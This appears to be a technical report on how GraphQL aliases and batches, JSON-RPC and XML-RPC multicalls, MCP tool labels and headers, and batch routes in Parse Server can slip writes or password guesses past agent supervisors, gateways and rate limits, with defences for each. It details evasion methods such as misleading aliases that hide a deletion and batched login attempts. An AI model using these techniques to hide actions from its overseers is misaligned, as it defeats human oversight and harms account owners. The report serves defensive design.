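Codex's settings and httpjail's read-only rule allow only three listed methods, so they block QUERY. A filter that lists forbidden methods instead would allow QUERY unless someone had added it to the list. One of Coder's example rules works this way, allowing every method except DELETE on a list of hosts.

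Refusing QUERY does little harm for now because few servers use it. By September 2026, a core HTTP library for Rust had merged support, while several other projects were still tracking the work (InfoQ, 2026). If many APIs later move their searches from POST to QUERY, a filter that refuses it will block safe reads. Users might then permit POST to get their work done, which would be much worse because it would also let most API writes through.

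Allowing QUERY would carry about the same risk of unexpected writes as allowing GET, but a greater risk of data theft. A QUERY request's body can hold far more data than a URL, and httpjail's rules and request log cover the URL but not the body, so an investigator could no longer see what data the agent had sent. It therefore makes sense to allow QUERY only for hosts that need it and to cap the request size.

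After some redirects, a client may turn a POST into a GET and drop the body, but Reschke and colleagues rule this out for QUERY. Unless the server explicitly redirects the client to a result it can fetch by GET, the client sends the whole query again to the new address. If that address belongs to another host, the proxy has to check it against the domain list before letting the body through.

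## GraphQL: aliases and array batches that put many operations in one request

GraphQL clients usually send even their reads by POST, so a user whose agent needs a GraphQL service has to configure a read-only method filter to allow POST to that service's URL. The filter then lets the agent empty the user's saved list as well as look up a price, since both operations send a POST to `/graphql`.

### Aliases, arrays and named operations

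Suppose shop.example offers a GraphQL API for its wish list, the saved items of the earlier examples. Each GraphQL request carries a document, the text that describes what the client wants. The earlier query for names and prices, `query { savedItems { name price } }`, is a short one. This one calls the same mutation three times:

```
mutation {
  first:  removeSavedItem(id: 17) { name }
  second: removeSavedItem(id: 18) { name }
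  third:  removeSavedItem(id: 19) { name }
}
```

The words `first`, `second` and `third` are aliases. A server normally labels each result with the name of the field that produced it, so three results from one field would have the same label. GraphQL's specification therefore lets the client choose the labels. The labels also affect how many times a call runs, because the server merges identical calls that share a label and runs them once. If a request contains two identical calls that add a lamp to the cart, the server adds only one lamp unless the calls have different aliases, in which case it adds two.

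Array batching sends a list of separate documents:

```
[
  { "query": "query { savedItems { name price } }" },
  { "query": "mutation { removeSavedItem(id: 17) { name } }" }
]
```

The server runs both documents and returns a list of two results. Batching is useful to websites because the parts of a modern web page often request their data separately, and bundling those requests helps keep the data consistent, according to Apollo's *Query Batching*. Apollo makes widely used GraphQL software, including a server and a router that passes requests on to other servers.

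Almost every GraphQL server supports aliases because they are part of the language. Array batching is not part of the language's specification, so each server's developers decide whether to offer it. The specification's September 2025 edition was its first since October 2021, according to *Announcing the September 2025 Edition of the GraphQL Specification* (Byron, 2025).

When a document contains several named operations, like the earlier one with `List` and `Remove`, the server runs only the operation that the client selects, and returns an error if the client selects none. Such a document is therefore not a batch, although GraphQL's developer guide *Security* describes a document with several named queries as "batched operations". A supervisor that followed this description would count operations that never run.

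GraphQL's documentation uses "operation" for a whole query or mutation. Here, the mutation with three aliases counts as three operations because the server removes three items.

### From one POST to three removals

When the aliased mutation arrives, the web server records one POST to one URL and passes the body to the GraphQL software. That software parses the document, finds three top-level fields, and calls each field's resolver, the function that carries out the operation. The resolver for `removeSavedItem` runs with item 17, then 18, then 19, and each call finishes before the next begins. GraphQL's specification requires this order for top-level mutation fields so that their writes don't interfere with each other.

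The order applies only within a document. Apollo's router runs the documents in an array at the same time, so the query in the array above may return the list with or without item 17. A supervisor can't assume that a read placed before a removal shows the list as it was before the removal.

If the removal of item 18 fails, the server normally puts an empty result and an error message in the response and goes on to item 19, provided the API's definition allows an empty result there. GraphQL's procedure includes no step that restores item 17. For the common JSON response format, GraphQL's draft standard for HTTP recommends status code 200 even when some calls fail. The log could therefore show the same line for three successful removals and for two successes and a failure:

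```
POST /graphql  200
```

Putting many login attempts in one request also hides the failed ones. A monitoring tool that looks for a series of "unauthorized" status codes will find none.

### Counting the operations

If a client sends r requests a minute, each with b documents, and each document contains a aliased calls, the server performs

```
r × b × a
```

operations a minute. Suppose shop.example limits each client to 20 requests a minute but accepts 10 documents per request and 50 calls per document. A client can then perform 20 × 10 × 50 = 10,000 operations a minute without exceeding the limit. The shop could change these numbers in several ways:

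| Change at shop.example | Calculation | Operations a minute |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 × 10 × 50 | 10,000 |
| halve the request limit | 10 × 10 × 50 | 5,000 |
| turn off array batching | 20 × 1 × 50 | 1,000 |
| allow one call per document | 20 × 10 × 1 | 200 |
| turn off array batching and allow one call per document | 20 × 1 × 1 | 20 |

Halving the request limit inconveniences every ordinary client and still permits 5,000 operations.

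Hot Chocolate, a GraphQL server for .NET, also supports variable batching, in which the client sends one document with a list of variable sets and the server runs the document once for each set. *Batching*, part of the documentation from its developer, ChilliCream, gives a default maximum of 1,024 operations per batch. A document with a single call and no aliases could thus request 1,024 removals. With variable batching, the formula becomes r × b × v × a, where v is the number of variable sets.

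Even this count can be too low, because one call may make many changes. If the shop's developers had written a mutation `removeSavedItems(ids: [17, 18, 19])`, a client could remove the whole list with one unaliased call.

### Checkmarx's demonstration and earlier reports

Checkmarx's *Didn’t Notice Your Rate Limiting* demonstrates how a batch can escape a limit. The security company built a GraphQL API that allowed five requests a second and reported the limit in its response headers. Headers of this kind typically look like this:

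```
RateLimit-Limit: 5
RateLimit-Remaining: 4
RateLimit-Reset: 1
```

The server's rate-limit headers give the limit, the number of requests left, and the seconds until the count starts again. Checkmarx tried to log in to one account with 100 common passwords. When it sent the passwords in separate requests, the first five attempts received normal responses and the server refused the rest with 429, the status code for too many requests. When it sent the same 100 attempts as an array in one request, the server returned status 200 with 100 results. One of them contained a session token, because the account's password was among the 100.

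The demonstration ran on Checkmarx's own test system, so it shows how the attack works but not how many real services are vulnerable. Checkmarx says servers often don't limit batch size, but gives no figures. The rate-limit headers could also mislead an agent that uses them to pace itself, because a batch of 100 operations would appear to use only one of its five requests.

The security company Wallarm had described the problem earlier, under the name "GraphQL Batching Attacks". In its examples, which used aliases, one request tried three logins, one of which succeeded, and another tried three one-time codes, short codes used as a second login step. Wallarm compared this to a known way of guessing passwords through WordPress's remote procedure calls. It could not send many logins to its example application because the server separately limited login attempts.

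Apollo turned request batching off by default in version 4 of its server after a similar report. According to a user's question on its forum, *Why is request batching disabled by default in v4?*, someone had pointed out that an attacker could use a batch to guess one-time codes despite a rate limit, and Apollo first added an option to turn batching off. In an older thread, *Limiting/disabling batching in apollo-server*, a user had asked for such an option because existing checks on expensive queries applied to each query separately, not to the whole batch.

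### Guessing, overload and unnoticed writes

Bypassing a rate limit does the most harm when an attack depends on repetition, such as guessing passwords or codes. The *GraphQL Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, also describes attackers finding users or other records by trying one ID after another. A web agent working for a legitimate user has little reason to do either, but a prompt injection could make it try.

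Even without an attacker, an agent trying to be thorough could accidentally write a query that overloads the server. GraphQL's *Security* gives the example of a query that requests the same person's friends under 100 aliases. The query looks small because it has few levels, but the database has to look up the friends 100 times. Nested lists can be much worse. ChilliCream's *Cost Analysis* describes a query with four nested lists of up to 50 entries each, which requests as many as 6,250,000 reviews without any aliases or array batches.

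The main concern for anyone supervising an agent is an unnoticed write. A supervisor can miss one by judging the request by its URL, the name of the operation, or only the first document in a batch. The URL doesn't show whether a request writes, because GraphQL's draft for HTTP forbids servers to require different URLs for queries and mutations. Checking only the first document can miss a write that follows a read. Coupar's *Batching*, which announced array batching for the GraphQL platform Grafbase, gives an ordinary example of a query followed by a mutation.

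OWASP warns that firewalls and other security tools will probably miss batching attacks because each batch arrives as a single request. This is true of tools that count requests, but some gateways also parse the GraphQL documents in those requests. For instance, MuleSoft's *GraphQL Operation Limits Policy* describes a gateway that rejects documents with too many aliases, top-level fields or levels of nesting.

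### Names that the client chooses

The name of a GraphQL operation and its aliases come from the client, and they don't influence what the server does. The following document is a valid way to remove item 17:

```
mutation ListSavedItems {
  savedItems: removeSavedItem(id: 17) { name }
}
```

The operation's name suggests a read, and the alias matches the name of a harmless field. The response doesn't reveal the removal either, because the server uses the alias as the label:

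```
{ "data": { "savedItems": { "name": "Lamp" } } }
```

GraphQL's specification states that an alias doesn't change the field's real name, which the server uses to find the resolver. A supervisor should also identify fields by their real names, and it should ignore comments and descriptions in the document. The specification allows a client to write a description above an operation but requires the server to disregard it. A supervisor that uses a language model might instead rely on a description such as "Shows the saved list".

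A misleading name can be accidental. If an agent starts with a query called `ListSavedItems` and later rewrites it as a mutation, it may keep the old name.

The supervisor also has to find all the calls. A GraphQL document can define fragments, reusable groups of fields, and a mutation may contain only a fragment's name while the removals stand further down. Conditions called `@skip` and `@include` can switch individual fields off or on, depending on the variables sent with the document. A reliable count would therefore take roughly these steps:

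```
for each document in the request:
    if the client sent only an ID, look up the text
    select the operation that the client named
    copy in the fragments
    for each set of variables:
        leave out the fields that the conditions switch off
        record the real name and arguments of each top-level field
```

A supervisor can use that list to ask the user to approve "remove items 17, 18 and 19" instead of "send one GraphQL request". If it can't complete a step, for example because it doesn't recognise an ID, it should hold the request. This check still relies on the server's developers having put every write under mutations.

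### Limits on batches and aliases

The easiest defence is to turn off array batching or limit the batch size. Apollo advises operators to measure the batches their clients send and set the maximum a little above the largest. It reports that the vast majority of batches contain fewer than 10 requests. When a batch exceeds the limit, Apollo's router rejects the whole batch, which is safer than running only the requests that fit.

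A batch limit doesn't restrict aliases. Apollo's *Request Limits* describes separate settings for them, and its example configuration allows 30 aliases and 20 top-level fields per operation. With those settings and a batch limit of 10, one request could still contain 200 removals, 20 in each of 10 operations. The router also has a mode that only logs a warning when a document exceeds a limit. This mode helps operators choose limits, but if they forget to turn it off, the limits aren't enforced.

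A general limit on aliases also affects harmless reads, such as a page that requests a picture in two sizes. Escape's *Avoid GraphQL Denial of Service attacks through batching and aliasing* recommends allowing one call per field, with exceptions where clients need more. With the npm package *graphql-no-alias*, which supports this, a developer at shop.example could permit one `removeSavedItem` call per document but three calls to a query that fetches an item. The package checks individual documents, so the developer would still have to restrict arrays separately.

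Limits on top-level fields can fail because of how developers arrange an API. Some group related mutations under a common field:

```
mutation {
  saved {
    first:  remove(id: 17)
    second: remove(id: 18)
  }
}
```

This document has one top-level field but performs two removals. The programmer Jordan Eldredge notes that this breaks GraphQL's specification, which allows side effects only in top-level mutation fields, and that the server may run the grouped calls in parallel. A supervisor that recorded only top-level fields would report one call to `saved`, so for an API like this it must also record the fields one level down.

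### Cost analysis

Cost analysis estimates how much work a document will cause, and the server refuses the document if the estimate is too high. In Hot Chocolate, each field whose resolver does real work, such as a database call, counts for 10 points by default, and a document may total at most 1,000. The shop's server would then accept a document with 100 removals and refuse one with 101.

Hot Chocolate adds up the cost across variable sets, so variable batching can't get around this limit. But it applies the limit separately to each document in an array batch. An operator who turned on array batching and kept the other defaults would in theory allow 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 removals in one HTTP request, although a 30-second timeout would probably stop many of them. ChilliCream plans to add up the costs of a whole array but hasn't said which version will do so.

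A limit per request also doesn't restrict how many requests a client sends. At 20 requests a minute with 100 items in each, a client could still remove 2,000 items a minute. GraphQL's *Security* suggests giving each client a budget for a certain period and subtracting the work each request requires. This limits the total, however the client divides it among requests, documents and aliases.

The estimate measures how much work an operation takes, not how much harm it can do. Deleting an account may take one database call and score as low as renaming a list. A developer can manually assign more points to sensitive mutations. If a login counts for 600 points and the limit is 1,000, for example, a document can contain only one login attempt. But scoring can't stop a single unwanted deletion unless the score is high enough to block every deletion.

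### Checks in the resolver

A check inside the resolver runs once for every call, however it arrived. If the `login` resolver had counted attempts per account and stopped after five, Checkmarx's batch would have tested at most five passwords. GraphQL's *Security* generally recommends placing rate limits in this part of the program rather than in the network layer. OWASP generally advises putting rate limits in a gateway or web server where possible, but its section on batching explains why those limits aren't enough and recommends counting in the code.

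The count has to stay correct when calls run at the same time. If the calls from 100 documents in an array all read the counter before any of them increases it, each will read zero earlier attempts and proceed. The resolver therefore has to check and increase the counter in a single step that other calls cannot interrupt.

OWASP also suggests excluding sensitive fields, such as passwords and one-time codes, from batching. Each attempt then needs its own HTTP request, so an ordinary request limit works again. Developers usually have to program this restriction themselves.

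Permission checks belong in the same place. GraphQL's draft for HTTP advises servers to let the API decide permissions during execution, rather than deciding them beforehand from the content of the request. One call in a batch can then fail for lack of permission while the others succeed. These checks do little to stop mistakes by an agent that has its user's full permissions, because the agent, like the user, is allowed to remove all forty saved items. A read-only login for the agent would prevent the damage, and a low limit on removals per hour would reduce it.

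### Approved documents

A company whose API serves only its own apps can reject any GraphQL document it hasn't approved. Its developers write and review the documents in advance and store each one on the server with an ID. The app sends the ID and the variables, and the server rejects any ID that isn't stored. GraphQL's *Security* calls the stored documents "trusted documents". Clients can't add aliases to them, so the reviewers decide how many calls each one contains.

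Accepting only approved documents doesn't work for public APIs, because outside developers need to write documents that the company can't foresee. It also doesn't restrict the variables. An approved document that removes one item will remove any item whose ID the client supplies, and the client may be able to send that document many times in an array or with many variable sets.

The list of approved documents gives even less protection when a web agent works in a browser. It stops the agent from composing a new mutation, but if the agent clicks the shop's cross by mistake, the shop's own page sends the approved removal document and the list allows it.

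### Default settings

Most of the servers compared here have array batching off by default. Apollo's *Operation Request Format* documents this for Apollo Server, and The Guild's *Batching* documents it for GraphQL Yoga, another JavaScript server. Juniper, a GraphQL library for Rust, accepts arrays through its standard web server integrations without further configuration. Default limits on the number of aliases or fields in a document are less common. Apollo's configuration reference for its router shows no default limit on aliases or top-level fields, and The Guild's *Hive Router Configuration* shows none for aliases. ChilliCream's *Request Limits* lists a maximum of 2,048 fields per document for Hot Chocolate.

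| Software | Defaults |
|---|---|
| Apollo Server | array batching off |
| Apollo Router | array batching off, with no maximum size if turned on; no limit on aliases or top-level fields |
| GraphQL Yoga | array batching off |
| Hive Router | no limit on aliases |
| Hot Chocolate | array batching off, variable batching on; at most 1,024 operations per batch, 2,048 fields and 1,000 cost points per document |
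| Juniper integrations | array batching on |

With array batching off, b in the formula is 1, but a is often limited only by the maximum request size. The table gives defaults, but an operator may have turned batching on to speed up a website or added limits that the software doesn't include.

Apollo Router counts a whole batch as one request for its rate limits but bills each document in it as a separate operation, so the count needed for a per-operation limit is available. The router also reports batch sizes, which operators can use to set alerts for unusually large batches.

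Batching can also weaken checks other than rate limits. In August 2026, GitLab fixed a security flaw that let GET requests run mutations, and the fix concerned the code that handles several documents at once. Developers who turn on batching should repeat their tests for permissions and forged requests, this time putting each test's document inside an array.

### GraphQL tools built for agents

An agent can use a GraphQL API without a browser. Many do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Apollo's MCP Server turns GraphQL documents into such tools. A removal tool for shop.example could use this one:

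```
mutation RemoveSavedItem($id: ID!) {
  removeSavedItem(id: $id) { name }
}
```

The agent sees a tool that takes an item's ID, and Apollo's program sends the GraphQL document. Each tool call removes one item, so a supervisor that counts calls also counts removals.

The server can also let the model write its own GraphQL documents through a tool called `execute`. The model could then include any number of aliases, and one call might remove the whole list. Apollo's *Exercise 3*, from a developer workshop, states that this tool is off by default and advises keeping it off.

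A separate setting, `mutation_mode`, controls writes. According to Apollo's list of options, it has three values and defaults to `none`:

| Value | Mutations prepared by developers | Mutations written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | blocked | blocked |
| `explicit` | allowed | blocked |
| `all` | allowed | allowed |

graphql2mcp, a smaller project, also offers agents only queries unless a developer chooses otherwise. Its *Mutation Configuration* explains that this default is meant to keep agents from triggering destructive operations by accident.

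These settings distinguish reads from writes better than a method filter does, because they act on the type of GraphQL operation and leave POST available for queries. `explicit` seems best for an agent that must make some changes. It still lets the agent remove the wrong item or call the removal tool forty times, so a supervisor should ask for approval before the agent uses such tools and limit how often it can use them.

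The prepared tools can also change after someone has approved them. Apollo's *Define MCP Tools* warns that the server can reload its documents while running, which may alter a tool's name, description or inputs. If a developer added a second removal to the document behind `RemoveSavedItem`, the agent's next call to that tool would run both removals under the same name. A supervisor should tie its approval to the text of the document and ask again when that text changes.

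None of this applies to requests that bypass the MCP server. A coding agent that can run commands might send a mutation directly to `/graphql` if it finds a valid access token. An operator could set up a separate Apollo router that serves only agents and turn on its `forbid_mutations` setting, which is off by default. Apollo's *Config File Reference* also describes how the MCP server can attach fixed headers to every GraphQL request, which an operator could use to supply a read-only token. For this to work, the resolvers have to check the token's permissions on every call, including calls in queries that a developer should have written as mutations.

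## WordPress and the Model Context Protocol: batched remote procedure calls

Checkmarx tried its 100 passwords on its own test system. Attackers had done much the same to real WordPress sites in 2015, using a function that runs a list of remote procedure calls.

### Password guessing through system.multicall

WordPress, which runs a large share of all websites, accepts remote procedure calls in a format called XML-RPC. Apps and plugins use these calls to read and edit a site, and send them all to `/xmlrpc.php`. The function `system.multicall` takes a list of other calls, runs them and returns a list of results. Each call that needs a login carries its own username and password, so a client can put a different password in each one.

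Sucuri, a website security company, saw the first attack of this kind on September 10, 2015. Most attackers used `wp.getCategories`, which only lists a site's categories but requires a password. Each password guess added an entry to the list of results, which was an error if the guess was wrong and the site's categories if it was right. The web server's log showed hundreds of guesses as one successful POST.

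An attacker could try thousands of passwords with three or four requests. SecurityWeek reported that Sucuri observed more than 60,000 such requests on October 7 alone, each with hundreds or thousands of guesses. Even at a hundred guesses per request, that is six million guesses in a day. Sucuri did not say how many succeeded.

Site owners had no simple way to block the attack. Closing `/xmlrpc.php` broke plugins such as Jetpack, and blocking `wp.getCategories` alone didn't help because dozens of other functions also check a password. Sucuri advised blocking `system.multicall` at a firewall, since hardly anyone used it legitimately. A commenter who had tested such a rule replied that WordPress's own mobile apps seemed to use the function. Another pointed out that WordPress's setting for removing individual functions didn't cover `system.multicall` because it came from a separate library.

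One reader proposed a simpler fix, rejecting the rest of the request after one wrong password. According to a later comment on the same post, WordPress has done this since version 4.4, released in December 2015. If the first guess in a batch of 500 is wrong, WordPress doesn't test the other 499. The attacker has to send those in separate requests, which an ordinary request limit can catch.

The fix does not affect a client with the right password. The functions Sucuri listed include `wp.deletePost`, so an agent with a valid login could presumably still delete many posts in one request.

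### Three reads and a write in one JSON-RPC batch

JSON-RPC 2.0, a newer format, also lets a client send a batch of calls as an array. Each call names its method, which here means the function to run, not an HTTP method such as GET or POST. Most calls also have an `id`, which lets the client match each reply to its call. A call without an `id` is a notification, and the server doesn't reply to it.

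JSON-RPC's specification lets the server run the calls in a batch at the same time and in any order. Developers argued over such details when they designed the feature. Matt (MPCM) (2009) wrote in *JSON-RPC 2.0 Batch Discussion* that the format had traditionally left batching out because people disagreed about it, and that people still had questions about how to treat notifications.

An agent comparing prices at shop.example might send this batch:

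```
[
  {"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "saved.list"},
  {"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "price.get", "params": {"item": 17}},
  {"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "method": "price.get", "params": {"item": 18}},
  {"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "saved.remove", "params": {"item": 17}}
]
```

It holds three reads and one write. The write has no `id`, so the shop's response contains three results, all from reads. Suppose the request passes through a gateway, a program that relays traffic between clients and servers and can refuse some of it. What the gateway records depends on what it examines:

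| What the gateway examines | What it records |
|---|---|
| HTTP method and URL | one POST to `/rpc` |
| The first call | `saved.list` |
| The results in the response | three successful reads |
| Every call in the array | three reads and one removal |

If the gateway's approval prompt names only the first call, the user agrees to view the saved list, but the request also removes the lamp. The agent may not notice the removal either, because it receives no confirmation or error for that call. As with a GraphQL array, the list it gets back may still include the lamp.

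To check every call in a batch, a gateway also needs the whole request body. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry organization that hosts the Model Context Protocol, describes a gateway feature that gives a rule only the beginning of a body too large for the gateway's buffer. The rule could therefore miss a removal at the end of a long batch. In the same gateway, a rule that denies certain requests blocks nothing if the gateway fails to evaluate it. Its documentation therefore recommends rules that state what a request must look like, because the gateway then blocks the request if evaluation fails.

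### How MCP added batches and dropped them again

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sends its messages as JSON-RPC. Its March 26, 2025 version added support for batches (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025).

MCP added the batching requirement for compatibility with JSON-RPC. In *Explicitly require JSON-RPC batch support*, Justin Spahr-Summers (2025), one of MCP's creators, noted that MCP's specification had never mentioned batching and that its software libraries mostly didn't support it, which technically broke JSON-RPC's rules. Spahr-Summers opened the pull request (a proposed change to the text) on March 25 and merged it the next day. When a reviewer suggested using batches to resend missed messages and thought their size would need a limit, Spahr-Summers replied that each implementation could set its own.

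Others questioned the feature after it was added. One developer asked whether it had any purpose beyond compatibility. Another asked how a server should handle a batch of three calls if only one reported progress while running.

The next version, dated June 18, 2025, removed batching, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Speakeasy's *MCP release notes* quotes the maintainers as saying there was "no compelling use case for batching" and adds that some users disagreed. Security wasn't among the stated reasons, but the removal makes a supervisor's work easier because each request again carries one tool call.

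The removal came without warning. In *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, Delimarsky (2026) cited it as one of several features that the maintainers had retired without a consistent process. The resulting policy normally requires a feature to be marked as deprecated for at least twelve months before the maintainers can remove it. They can shorten this to 90 days if the feature poses an active security risk.

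Some servers may still support the March 2025 version and accept arrays. A supervisor should therefore refuse any MCP request whose body is an array, unless it can check each call inside.

### One message per request in the 2026 version

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), part of the version of July 28, 2026, requires each HTTP request to carry a single JSON-RPC message. As with GraphQL, reads and writes both go by POST. To help gateways, the client copies parts of the message into headers. A removal at shop.example would look like this, leaving out some required fields:

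```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: remove_saved_item

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "remove_saved_item", "arguments": {"item": 17}}}
```

The gateway can read the tool's name from `Mcp-Name` without parsing the body. Model Context Protocol (2026) presented this as an improvement for operators, whose gateways previously had to inspect each message's contents.

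A request could name `list_saved_items` in the header and `remove_saved_item` in the body, so that the gateway allows a read but the server performs a write. The specification therefore requires the server to compare the two names and reject the request with status 400 if they differ. Servers written for older versions of the specification don't make this comparison, so a gateway that relies on the headers should also check the version and reject requests that give an older one or none.

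Reading the body has a similar risk if the gateway and the server parse it differently. GitLab's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026) describes a gateway that didn't follow JSON-RPC's rule that field names are case-sensitive, which could let a message bypass security controls.

A server can also mark individual arguments for clients to copy into headers, which the Agentic AI Foundation considers an underrated part of the new version. If the shop marked `item`, the request above would include another header, such as `Mcp-Param-Item: 17`, and a gateway could use it to refuse removals of particular items. But clients can copy only single values: text, whole numbers, and true or false. If the shop offered a `remove_saved_items` tool that took a list, the gateway would have to parse the body to check the list, unless the shop limited the tool to one item.

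The July version also removed sessions and the exchange of messages that used to open them, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A server that needs to keep data between calls gives the client a handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. This can hide what a call does. Suppose the shop's `checkout` tool takes only `basket: "b7"`. The request contains everything the protocol requires, but a supervisor can't tell from it whether the user is about to buy one lamp or forty. The supervisor has to keep a record of the earlier calls or look up the basket before asking for approval.

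### Tool labels and how far to trust them

The March 2025 version of MCP also introduced labels that servers use to describe their tools. `readOnlyHint` indicates whether a tool only reads. For a tool that does more than read, `destructiveHint` indicates whether it can destroy something or only adds to what is there. A third label marks tools that a client can safely call again with the same arguments, and a fourth marks tools that deal with the outside world.

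A client that trusts shop.example could use the labels like this:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | What the client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_saved_items` | true | not relevant | run it without asking |
| `add_to_cart` | false | false | ask, without a special warning |
| `remove_saved_item` | false | true | warn the user and ask |
| a tool without labels | false by default | true by default | warn the user and ask |

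By default, a tool without labels counts as a potentially destructive write. The client receives the labels with the tool's description, before any call, so they avoid Prescod's 2002 objection to Holtman's header, which marked a request as safe only after the server had acted on it.

Like HTTP's safe methods, the labels indicate intended behavior but don't guarantee it. A GET expresses what the client wants, while `readOnlyHint` is the server's description of its own tool, which a malicious server has reason to falsify. Model Context Protocol (2026) warned on its blog that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Under the specification, clients are to treat all labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

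Spahr-Summers asked during the original review how a client could use a label that it can't trust. If the server is unknown, the client probably shouldn't use the label to decide whether to skip a confirmation. The labels are more useful inside a company that runs both the servers and the agents. Even there they can be wrong by accident, for instance if a developer forgets that `list_saved_items` also clears the "price dropped" marks.

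`destructiveHint` can also mislead, because a developer could correctly set it to false for a tool that only adds records, such as one that places orders or grants someone access. A supervisor that asks for approval only before destructive calls would let the agent buy things or grant access without approval. It should ask before the agent uses any tool that isn't read-only, and make exceptions one at a time.

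A single label per tool doesn't fit tools that can both read and write. Apollo's `execute` tool, for example, does one or the other depending on the GraphQL document. Labelling it as a write triggers a confirmation prompt even for harmless queries, and a read-only label would be false unless the server blocks mutations. The Model Context Protocol working group on tool labels lists labels that vary by call as an open question.

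As of March 2026, few clients made much use of the labels. Many servers shipped without them, and clients differed in how strictly they applied the cautious defaults. No client showed the labels in its approval prompts, according to the blog post. The closest thing in wide use was a read-only mode in GitHub's MCP software, which about 17% of its users had turned on. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anything that must be guaranteed.

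### Batch routes in Parse Server and Kargo

Two 2026 security advisories for Parse Server show how a batch can bypass checks that work for every other request. Parse Server is open-source software that gives app developers a ready-made server for their data. Its `/batch` address accepts a list of smaller requests, each for a different part of the API.

An ordinary request to Parse Server first passes through a layer of general checks, including the rate limit, and then reaches the router, which finds the code to run. A batch went through the general checks once. The batch code then handed each inner request directly to the router:

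```
POST /login  ->  rate limit  ->  router  ->  login code

POST /batch  ->  rate limit  ->  batch code
                                   login 1    ->  router  ->  login code
                                   ...
                                   login 100  ->  router  ->  login code
```

An attacker could therefore exceed an address's request limit by putting many requests to it in one batch, as OSV's *GHSA-775h-3xrc-c228* (2026) explained in March. Parse Server's developers fixed this by counting the batch's requests to each rate-limited address before running any of them. If any count exceeds that address's limit, the server rejects the whole batch.

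The advisory acknowledges that the fix counts only the calls in the current batch, not earlier requests in the same period. With a limit of ten logins a minute, a client could make ten separately and another ten in a batch. The advisory recommends a proxy or web application firewall for fuller protection, but one that counts HTTP requests would have the original flaw. It has to count the calls inside each batch, or block `/batch` if no app needs it.

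In June, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50008* (2026) reported a similar flaw in a different check. Parse Server lets an operator list the API addresses that outside clients may use, but it compared only the outer address with this list. If the list included `/batch`, an inner request could reach any address the operator had left off. Logins and data permissions still applied to every inner request, according to GitHub's advisory, which limited the damage.

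This flaw first appeared in version 9.8.0, after the developers had repaired the rate limit in a 9.5.2 test version. They had evidently fixed one check to handle batches, then forgotten about batches when they added another. Their second repair is more likely to last because it moved the comparison into shared code that both the outer layer and the batch code now call.

Kargo, a tool that automates software releases, had a flaw that let callers bypass authorisation. According to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, the flaw was in the endpoints for creating several resources at once, which accept multiple documents in one request. It affected both of Kargo's APIs from version 1.7.0, and the developers fixed it in versions 1.7.8, 1.8.11 and 1.9.3.

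### Checking every call before running any

A server that accepts batches should unpack them before it decides anything. At shop.example, the procedure could be:

```
parse the whole body, or refuse it
if it holds more than 20 calls, refuse it
for each call:
    check the caller's permission for this function and these arguments
    add it to the caller's total for the current minute
if any call is forbidden or over the limit:
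    log the reason and run nothing
otherwise:
    run the calls and log each one with its outcome
```

The running total closes the gap that Parse Server's repair left open. The log needs a line for every call, including notifications, with a shared number that links calls from the same HTTP request. An investigator can then find the removal and see that it arrived with three reads.

Refusing the whole batch matters when the calls depend on each other. If an agent asks for four prices and isn't allowed to see one of them, the shop can still return the other three. But suppose an agent tries to move a lamp from the saved list to the cart with two calls, `cart.add` and `saved.remove`, and has permission only for removals. If the shop refused the first call and ran the second, the lamp would be in neither place. WordPress's rule of stopping at the first wrong password would not be enough for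 dependent calls, because any calls before the failure would have already run.

Checking in advance also can't catch every failure. The shop may sell its last lamp between the check and the call, and JSON-RPC allows the server to run the removal first. To be safe, the shop has to run both changes in a database transaction, which saves both or neither. It could also offer a single function, `saved.move_to_cart`, that does this internally. A supervisor could then show the user one call whose name describes the whole change. But a transaction covers only the shop's own database, so if one of the calls sends an email or charges a card, the shop should run it only after the others have succeeded.

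## ceLLMate and ClawBench: blocking an agent's requests by URL, method and body

A user can't add permission checks to someone else's website, but their browser can read the method, URL and body of each request before encrypting it. ceLLMate, a research system from December 2025 that has since been revised, uses this access to restrict what an agent can do in a logged-in session. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same access to test agents on live websites without placing real orders. Both systems examine more of a request than a method filter does, but someone has to describe the relevant requests in advance.

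### Why ceLLMate checks requests instead of clicks

A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, which have no fixed effect. Pressing Enter can start a search or send a message. A hostile page can replace a harmless button with a dangerous one after the agent looks at the page but before it clicks. A rule that permits some clicks and forbids others would therefore be hard to write and easy to bypass.

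Requests are more stable because the browser normally has to send one to the shop whether the agent places an order by mouse, keyboard or script, and the shop's code determines what that request does. One rule for that request covers every way of triggering it through the page. Like a method filter, the rule also works if an attacker completely controls the agent.

But a browser doesn't know what a request means on a particular site. ceLLMate's developers propose that each site publish an agent sitemap, a list that maps requests to named actions. An entry gives the HTTP method, a URL pattern, any required content in the body, and a description of the action. Their main example is Amazon, for which a simplified sitemap could contain these entries:

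| Request | Action |
|---|---|
| GET `/gp/cart/view.html*` | ViewCart |
| POST `/cart*` | UpdateCart |
| POST `/checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*` | PlaceOrder |

The asterisks stand for any text. An entry can also define arguments, values that a rule needs, such as the total price of an order. Amazon shows the total on the checkout page but doesn't include it in the order request, so the entry specifies where on the page to find it.

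### A purchase limit, step by step

Policies allow, forbid or set conditions for the named actions. A site's developers can write them, as can a company's administrators or trusted volunteers like those who maintain lists for ad blockers. Suppose a user asks an agent to view the shopping cart on Amazon and check out if the total is under 50 dollars. ceLLMate would turn this into roughly the following rules:

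```
site:      amazon.com
policies:  view_shopping_cart
           purchase_amount_leq, with maxAmount = 50

ViewCart    ->  allow
UpdateCart  ->  block
PlaceOrder  ->  allow if the total is at most 50
```

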